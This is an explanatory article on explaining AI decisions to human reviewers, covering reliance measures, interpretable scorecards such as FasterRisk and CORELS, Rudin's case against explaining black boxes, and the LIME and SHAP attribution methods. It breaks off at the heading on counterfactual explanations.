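# Explaining AI decisions to human reviewers: interpretable models, ranked options and decision aids

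## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to the person who must review it?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most present systems learn from data and contain no such rules, so engineers may instead keep the model simple, run a second procedure that probes it, or show text that the system itself writes. Explanations matter wherever a person, the reviewer, has the authority to accept, change or reject an AI system's output, as with diagnoses, loans, bail rulings and the finished work of AI agents.

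The MASAI breast screening trial in southern Sweden is an example of what a reviewer sees. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that radiologists read about half of some 80,000 examinations with the help of an AI system. The system gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologist saw in the worklist and again on the image monitor. For the roughly three in ten examinations that scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. One radiologist read each examination that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10.

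According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, this procedure caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual two readers without AI, at the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. All these figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the marks contributed. The marks show the reader where to look and attach a number to that place, but they don't give a reason.

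A screen could show a good deal more than that:

- a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output (on an image, usually a heat map);
- a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output;
- a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time;
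- similar past cases whose outcome doctors already know;
- the model itself, if it is short enough to print;
- a reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer, in full or as a summary.

### Who is asking

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) consider an explanation meaningful only if its intended recipient understands it. They add that developers and end users will want different things from an explanation.

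When an AI system refuses a loan, the loan officer needs to know whether the refusal is right. The most useful explanation gives the officer something to check against the file, such as a debt that the system has counted twice. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the answer, and credit and data-protection laws give applicants some right to this information. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), which covers an earlier draft of the NIST document, describes a category of explanation for this purpose called "user benefit", and its example is the reason for a loan decision. The developer wants to know whether the model is broken. One image classifier from 2017 identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. A developer who discovers a fault like this can retrain the model.

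An explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. "With €300 more in monthly income, the system would have approved the loan" gives the applicant a target, but it doesn't help the loan officer judge whether the refusal was right, because a bad model produces counterfactuals like this that are just as specific as a good model's.

### Simple models, later accounts and the truth of either

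An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. For example, a scorecard might add two points for each missed payment and one for a recent change of job, with the loan refused if the total reaches five. The loan officer can check the result by redoing the sum. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure. LIME, a common procedure, fits a simple model that approximates the opaque one on cases similar to the one being explained, then measures how much each input mattered in the simple model.

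Explanations also differ in scope. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of one output and "global" for an explanation of the whole model. A reviewer working on a case mostly wants a local explanation. But knowing a global fact, such as that the model does badly on self-employed applicants, may make a loan officer more cautious than any breakdown of the individual score would.

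Unlike the scorecard, which is its own explanation, a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns to write plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to match the computation behind the decision. The paper also describes a hypothetical judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

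A faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct decision. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, and a faithful explanation may help a reviewer most when it reveals a bad reason. For example, if a heat map shows that a system relied on a copyright tag to label an image "horse", the reviewer has grounds to reject that answer.

### A hundred cases

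Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. Accepting its advice in any of the 20 wrong cases is over-reliance, and rejecting it in any of the 80 right ones is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded from earlier experiments that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance.

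| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 80 | 66 |
| Right advice, rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (over-reliance) | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 4 | 18 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **84** | **84** |
| Advice accepted in total | 96 | 68 |
| Correct decisions when working alone | 88 | 75 |
| Synergy | no | yes |

In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so two reviewers can be equally accurate but make different errors. For example, Reviewer A accepts all of the system's good recommendations but also 16 of its 20 mistakes. Reviewer B catches 18 of the mistakes but rejects 14 good recommendations, so each reviewer makes 16 errors. An employer would want to know which kind of reviewer it has, because A needs better reasons to doubt the system and B needs better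 reasons to trust it.

Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than the better of the two alone. B achieves it, with 84 against the system's 80 and B's own 75. A does not, because A would have got 88 right without any advice. The advice corrected 10 of A's errors, but A adopted 14 of the system's. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use "complementarity" whenever the person improves on the system alone, which A does, while Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for full synergy.

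How often a reviewer accepts advice says little about how well the reviewer chooses. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the reviewer accepts exactly 7 recommendations. Depending on which 7, the final score can be 10, 8, 6 or 4. They also give the score to expect from someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If the system is right with probability *p* and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its advice at random, expected accuracy is

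*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8, random acceptance at A's rate of 96% would yield about 78 correct decisions, and at B's rate of 68% about 61. So A's own judgement adds some 6 correct decisions to what blind acceptance at that rate would bring, and B's adds some 23. (A's four rejections were all justified. There were just very few of them.)

In this formula, expected accuracy rises with *a* whenever the system is right more than half the time. This complicates tests of explanations, because a change to the screen that makes people accept more advice can improve their results without teaching them anything about when the system errs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by comparing the reviewer with a rational decision-maker on the same task and splitting the reviewer's shortfall into two losses. One loss comes from following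 the system too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell the cases apart.

### How experiments measure reliance

In the most common study design, participants decide each case alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20. The review included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, so the field at large is probably less careful. The first answer matters because agreement with the advice is weak evidence that the participant relied on it. For example, a radiologist who was already going to recall a woman has not relied on a system that recommends recall.

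Schemmer and colleagues accordingly set aside the cases in which person and system agree from the start, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

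Of the two imaginary reviewers, A might have begun with 10 wrong answers where the advice was right and switched on all of them, and with 18 right answers where the advice was wrong and kept 4. A's ratios would then be 100% and 22%. If B switched on 10 of 24 wrong answers where the advice was right, and kept 18 of 19 right answers where it was wrong, B's ratios would be 42% and 95%. These figures are consistent with the table, and they show a difference between the reviewers that their shared score of 84 does not.

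The design has two drawbacks. People may anchor on their first answer, Schoeffer and colleagues note, and in much real work nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the advice. The alternative is to randomly assign people to groups, such as one with explanations and one without, and have each person decide once with the advice already on the screen. This is closer to ordinary practice, but the researcher can't tell what a given participant would have answered alone, and testing for synergy requires another group that works without the system. Some experiments combine the two designs, using random groups and two decisions per case.

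Under either design, the results need to be split by whether the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. A slightly greater willingness to agree with any advice would explain the gain just as well as a better ability to spot errors.

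Experiments use different tasks and scales, so reviews that pool them often convert each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average member of the better group outscores roughly 69% of the other group.

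### Why ratings of trust will not do instead

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they understood it. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with the advice, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues mention a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. A trust rating also usually describes the system as a whole, whereas a reviewer has to judge individual recommendations, for example by telling the 80 good ones in a batch of 100 from the 20 bad ones.

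*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured attitude and behaviour in the same people. Self-reported reliance on the system correlated with following its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a stronger correlation would only have predicted how often people followed the advice, not whether the advice they followed was right.

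In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a classifier's verdict. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, with borderline statistical support (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so measuring only trust would have missed the change in behaviour. The change did not amount to synergy, though. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. The experimenters had selected the reviews so that the classifier's advice was right only half the time.

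Satisfaction and understanding also have weaknesses as substitute measures. A fluent explanation can please people even when the advice is wrong. A loan officer may understand that the system refused an applicant because of a short credit history and still not know whether that person would repay. Some studies ask about intentions instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a language-model chat interface for industrial tasks, recorded participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people will use a tool, but it doesn't show whether they should rely on it.

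Questionnaires are appealing partly because researchers can use them without knowing the right answer. To count cases of over-reliance, researchers need the right answer, which can take a long time to get. In MASAI, the researchers had to follow the women for two years after screening before they could count the cancers that were found after an all-clear.

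## Can the model itself be simple enough to read?

Some predictive models are short enough to fit on a card, and people used them long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points for facts about their record and background, and used the total to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole. The Apgar score for newborns dates from 1952. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, takes its name from the factors it counts. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke.

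Anyone can check a score like this by hand and object to what it counts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that Burgess's score counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. A reader can find that out in seconds, which would be much harder with a model of several thousand weights.

### Scoring a patient by hand

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the following score for patients who have a breast biopsy. The score estimates the risk that the lesion is malignant.

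| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

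A 67-year-old with an oval lesion and a circumscribed margin has a total of 3 − 2 − 5 = −4, which means a risk of 13.8%. If the margin were spiculated, the total would be 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 and the risk 57.6%. A doctor can therefore see that the estimated risk depends heavily on the margin, and can recheck the margin on the image.

The second table comes from the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

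risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total + *c*) / *m*)).

A constant *c* of −2 and a multiplier *m* of about 3.28 reproduce the printed figures. Our patient's total of −4 gives (−4 − 2) / 3.28 = −1.83, which converts to a risk of 1 / (1 + exp(1.83)) = 13.8%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.36. The formula gives 89% for the highest possible total, 9 points, but the card groups that total under "5 or more" at 71.4%, so a doctor who relies on the card alone would underestimate the risk for patients with the highest totals.

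The usual measure of quality for such scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This card's AUC was 0.853 on patients whose data the algorithm had not used for fitting.

### How an algorithm chooses the points

Experts used to choose the points by judgement, or else fitted an ordinary statistical model and rounded its weights. Newer methods treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let *y* be +1 for a patient whose lesion is malignant and −1 for one whose lesion is benign, and let *s* be the patient's points plus a constant. The algorithm looks for the points that minimise

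average of log(1 + exp(−*y* × *s*)) + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points),

where every point value must be a whole number, for example between −10 and 10. The first term is the logistic loss. A patient adds 0.11 to it if the model gave a probability of 90% to what turned out to be true, and 2.30 if it gave only 10%. The second term keeps the card short. With λ at 0.01, an extra input earns its place only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01.

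Requiring whole-number weights makes this hard. With 20 candidate inputs and 21 possible weights for each, there are more than 10²⁶ possible cards, and an algorithm can't improve a card through gradual adjustments as it can with fractional weights.

Rounding avoids the search but gives poor cards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three inputs disappear, and the strongest input counts the same as the third, although its weight was 75% larger. Tripling the weights before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is better but separates two inputs that were almost equal. Nobody knows in advance which multiplier will work best. The usual way to get a short model also causes a problem before rounding, because penalising large weights shrinks the weights that remain as well as removing the others.

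RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, solves the whole-number problem directly and produces cards that give a risk, whereas their earlier method, SLIM, produces cards that give a yes or no. RiskSLIM's solver discards whole regions of possible cards once it can prove that they contain nothing better than the best card so far. A completed search proves that no possible card is better, but it can take a long time. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM ran out of time on a credit dataset for every card with more than one input.

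FasterRisk gives up the guarantee of finding the best card and searches in three steps:

1. It builds a short model with fractional weights by adding one input at a time. At each stage it keeps the ten best partial models, because an input that looks second-best alone may do better in combination.
2. It swaps single inputs for others and keeps each variant whose loss is at most 30% higher.
3. It multiplies the weights of each variant by about 20 different constants and rounds them one by one. Each time, it picks the weight and the direction, up or down, that add least to an upper bound on the loss, given the rounding it has already done.

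The conversion from points to risk divides by the multiplier again, so the user sees only small whole numbers. FasterRisk produces a pool of different scorecards within minutes. On the six datasets in the main comparison, it consistently had the highest AUC, ahead of RiskSLIM and several rounding methods.

These cards can still be somewhat less accurate than other models. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) compared methods on eight hospital prediction tasks. The average AUC was 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression with fractional weights and 0.73 for a decision tree. They also argue that adding +5 and −3 at a bedside makes mistakes more likely. In their own method, a language model proposes yes-or-no rules (for example, that lung function has fallen by 15%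 from its five-year best), a program tests the rules on patient data, and each rule that survives is worth one point. The resulting checklists had an average AUC of 0.71. Eighteen clinicians compared them with FasterRisk's cards and judged the checklists easier to apply in 71% of comparisons, but they did not use either format on patients.

### Rules, trees and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies to a case decides it. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next one. Traditional algorithms build trees greedily, adding whichever question helps most at each step. Rudin says the resulting trees may use 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS, a method for rule lists that Rudin helped to develop, finds the list that minimises the share of wrong answers plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule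 must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding.

An additive model replaces the points with curves, one for each input:

total = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(income) + *f*₃(debt) + …

In an additive model, a loan officer might see that the curve for income climbs steeply up to €2,000 a month and then flattens. The officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees, most of which use only one input.

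Models of this form are limited because the effect of one input can't depend on another. A large debt may be harmless for someone with a high income and ruinous for someone without, but a single curve for debt gives it the same effect in both cases. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by complex interactions, though they remain competitive on tables of data generally, and on small datasets in particular. Explainable boosting machines can add a few terms for pairs of inputs, but this gives the officer more to read.

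*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably ahead on yes-or-no questions, which are what most reviewers face, so someone who wants a readable model for loan refusals has to try several.

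### Images

The biopsy card looks simple partly because a radiologist has already done the difficult work of judging its inputs, the shape and margin of the lesion, from the image. A readable model couldn't use the image's pixels instead, because its inputs need to mean something individually.

Concept models use a neural network to automate the radiologist's step of estimating named concepts, such as "spiculated margin". A simple model then combines these estimates into the answer. A reviewer who disagrees about the margin can correct that estimate and see how the answer changes. But somebody usually has to label the concepts in thousands of training images, and the network's estimates may still be wrong for reasons nobody can see.

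Prototype models compare an image with pieces of training images. In a bird classifier that Rudin describes, the network picks out typical parts during training, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird match these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The reviewer therefore sees the prototypes the model used, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so the reviewer can see that the throat matched but not whether it matched in colour, texture or lighting.

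### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, she says, it could replace the model, so an explanation that can't replace it must be wrong about the model in some cases. Two of her other arguments are about the person making the decision. Her main example for both is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

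COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the final score has little chance of noticing. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge is supposed to allow for it separately. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. If the model were readable, they could see which factors it leaves out.

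For comparison, Rudin prints a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false alarms on the Florida data. The list is crude, but a judge can see that it treats a 50-year-old with four old convictions the same as a 25-year-old with ten recent ones.

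The Florida result is good evidence that COMPAS's 130 questions and secret design added no accuracy, but it doesn't compare short rules with the best model that anyone could train. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks that it would be readable if its owner published it. However, she cites separate studies of re-arrest in which readable and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model where a readable one performs as well. Her more modest proposal is that organisations should have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

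### Why a simple model may exist

A more general argument starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. The Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind that fit almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

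*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument geometrically. It treats every possible model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for 50 separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least 50 simple models are nearly as good as the best.

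The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that can't be predicted from an application form, so beyond a certain point, making a model more complex does little to improve its predictions. The same researchers tried seven types of model on credit data that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition in explaining black boxes. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. The readable additive model was the most accurate, but its lead was smaller than the variation between test samples. A decision tree with six questions reached about 72%.

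The argument depends mostly on the assumption about δ. A short tree can approximate a longer tree well, but if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, even the nearest simple model may be a poor approximation. The argument is also weaker when there is little noise. A clear photograph of a sparrow contains nearly everything needed to name the species, so a complex model can keep improving long after a simple one has stopped.

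The Rashomon effect also limits what a reviewer can learn from a readable model. In the credit data, scrambling the values for the share of available credit each applicant was using raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the additive model's loss. A loan officer can see how either model reached its answer, but cannot conclude from either that heavy use of credit causes people to default.

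Cards that perform about equally well can also give the same patient different risks. Liu and colleagues' second card for the same biopsy data leaves out the oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. Its AUC is 0.859, practically the same as the first card's, but it gives our 67-year-old a total of −1 and a risk of 21.9%, compared with 13.8% on the first card. A doctor who had only the first card would not know that an equally good one puts the risk more than one and a half times as high.

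### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. Recent comparisons support this for some datasets but not others. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On five datasets, the better of two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored within 0.05 of XGBoost, a strong but opaque method that adds up many trees. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower than XGBoost.

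*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tables of data by Elo, a chess rating based on how often one method beats another. Explainable boosting machines scored 1292 and LightGBM, an opaque sum of trees, scored 1532. The 240-point gap means that LightGBM would win about 80% of the time, but Elo ignores the size of a win. The benchmark also measures how far each method is from the best one on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than that of explainable boosting machines and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. A 14.4% reduction would lower an error of 0.20 to about 0.17, which could matter a great deal in cancer screening but very little in deciding whom to send a brochure.

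Since then opaque models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. It takes in the labelled cases from a new table and predicts the remaining ones without further training, so it doesn't produce a formula for that table that somebody could print. In the benchmark results in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the tabular foundation model EXAONE-Tabular has a rating of 1747, while CatBoost, one of the strongest tree methods of 2025, has 1394. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1676 for its own foundation model, which placed it eleventh among 99 methods. Ratings from different years aren't comparable, but CatBoost was already well ahead of explainable boosting machines in 2025, so the gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably widened.

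This also weakens the Rashomon argument as people have usually applied it. Rudin measures "reasonably accurate" against boosted trees. If a foundation model sets a higher standard, fewer models will come close to it, and the simple ones may not. Some researchers are trying to combine the accuracy of foundation models with the readability of simple ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The reviewer can read these curves, although the network that produces them is opaque.

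No scorecard can do what a language model does with free text, so people who review a language model's work have to rely on explanations produced afterwards, on reasoning traces or on checking the work itself. For loans, re-arrest and many medical risks, a readable model may be as accurate as a complex one or several points less accurate, and the only way to find out is to fit both kinds to the same data.

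### Do people decide better with a model they can read?

A slightly less accurate model could still be the better choice if reviewers caught more of its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers matched the two models so that everyone saw the same prediction for nearly all the test apartments.

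In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. People who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately, so they understood it. They also said they were more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-input model were in theirs. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's figure.

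The researchers had also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. This is close to the situation in which Rudin expects readability to help, because the model visibly left out bedrooms, just as COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

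A second experiment with lower prices, typical of the US as a whole, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth added a warning to some screens that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. The researchers think that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and that guessing the model's price first may have anchored them to it. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, they worked with a single model, and the strangest apartments had no real selling price.

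The closest later test appears to be a field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, in which staff decided how many products to send to each store. Half the decisions came with advice from a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from an opaque model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*). *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) found that when staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque model's advice and performed better with it, even though the two models were similarly good. Interviews suggested that staff made up stories about why the weighted average was wrong and overruled it, which led to empty shelves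 and lost revenue.

So the visible model led people to rely on it too much in the apartment experiment and too little at Tapestry. But Tapestry employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and this may have persuaded them more than its opacity did.

Visible weights did help one group in the apartment study, the researchers. They could see from the weight of $350,000 per bathroom that the model would go wrong on apartments with too many bathrooms, and they designed their test cases accordingly. A hospital or bank could inspect a readable model in the same way before anyone uses it, and have the software warn reviewers about the kinds of case it handles badly.

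## How are opaque models explained afterwards, and are the explanations true?

A bank with an opaque model has no scorecard to show the loan officer, but it can run the model repeatedly on real or invented applications and compare the outputs. Most post-hoc explanations come from such comparisons. Others use a network's internal calculations or the cases in its training data.

These methods explain different things about the model. Much of the argument over whether their explanations are true comes from people mistaking an explanation of one thing for an explanation of another.

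### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps:

1. Split the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text, the entries in a patient's record or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed. (In an image, grey covers the missing patches.)
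3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*² / σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weights fall off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the opaque model's outputs from the parts present, using at most *K* parts. The best fit has the smallest total of weight × (opaque output − linear output)².

The reviewer sees the *K* coefficients, usually as bars. In one of the researchers' examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The bars show sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can see from them which entries in the record affect the prediction most when LIME removes them.

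Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways LIME can fail. The explanation may use the wrong parts. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no single patch can show that. The model may also be so irregular, even close to the case, that no linear model fits it. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the copies, so a screen could warn the doctor when the fit is poor. The random copies are another source of error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the fitting adds uncertainty that a single set of bars doesn't show.

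### Shapley values: dividing up the score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payment among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the players and its output as the payment.

Suppose two models estimate the risk that a borrower will default. An applicant has missed a payment (A) and has just changed jobs (B). The table gives each model's estimate for this applicant and for three people who differ from the applicant only in A, B or both.

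| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A alone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B alone | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

In Model 1, the two facts together raise the risk by 0.7. Adding A first raises it by 0.3, and B then adds another 0.4. Adding B first raises it by 0.1, and A then adds 0.6. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45 for A and (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 for B, adding up to 0.7.

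With *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

sum over all sets *S* of the other inputs of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [output with *S* and *i* − output with *S* alone],

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

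The loan officer sees a starting value and a bar for each input. The starting value is usually the average prediction for a sample of applicants, so the bars show how each input moved this applicant's score away from that average.

The bars don't show the interaction between the facts. In Model 1, A alone adds 0.3, B alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.3. The Shapley calculation splits this extra risk equally between A and B. Model 2 has the same bars even though it has no interaction.

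This matters if the officer wants to know what would change the outcome. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.6. Subtracting B's 0.25 from 0.90 leaves 0.65, which suggests the bank would have refused this person even without the job change. That is correct for Model 2, but in Model 1 the risk without the job change is 0.50, so the bank would have approved the loan.

LIME can give different numbers again, depending on how it weights the copies. If each missing fact halves a copy's weight, LIME's best linear fit to Model 1 gives A 0.50 and B 0.30. If the weights fall off much faster, the figures approach 0.60 and 0.40, the drops in risk from removing only A or only B. With equal weights they are 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values. All these figures are calculated correctly from the same four outputs.

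The calculation is harder for real models because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30 inputs. Most software therefore estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, does this by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

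Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants, often as though the inputs were unrelated. This can create a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's output for that impossible person affects the bars. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting attributions, discusses at length the choice of starting value and the treatment of missing inputs, because a bar of +0.45 means little unless the reader knows both.

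### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different answer

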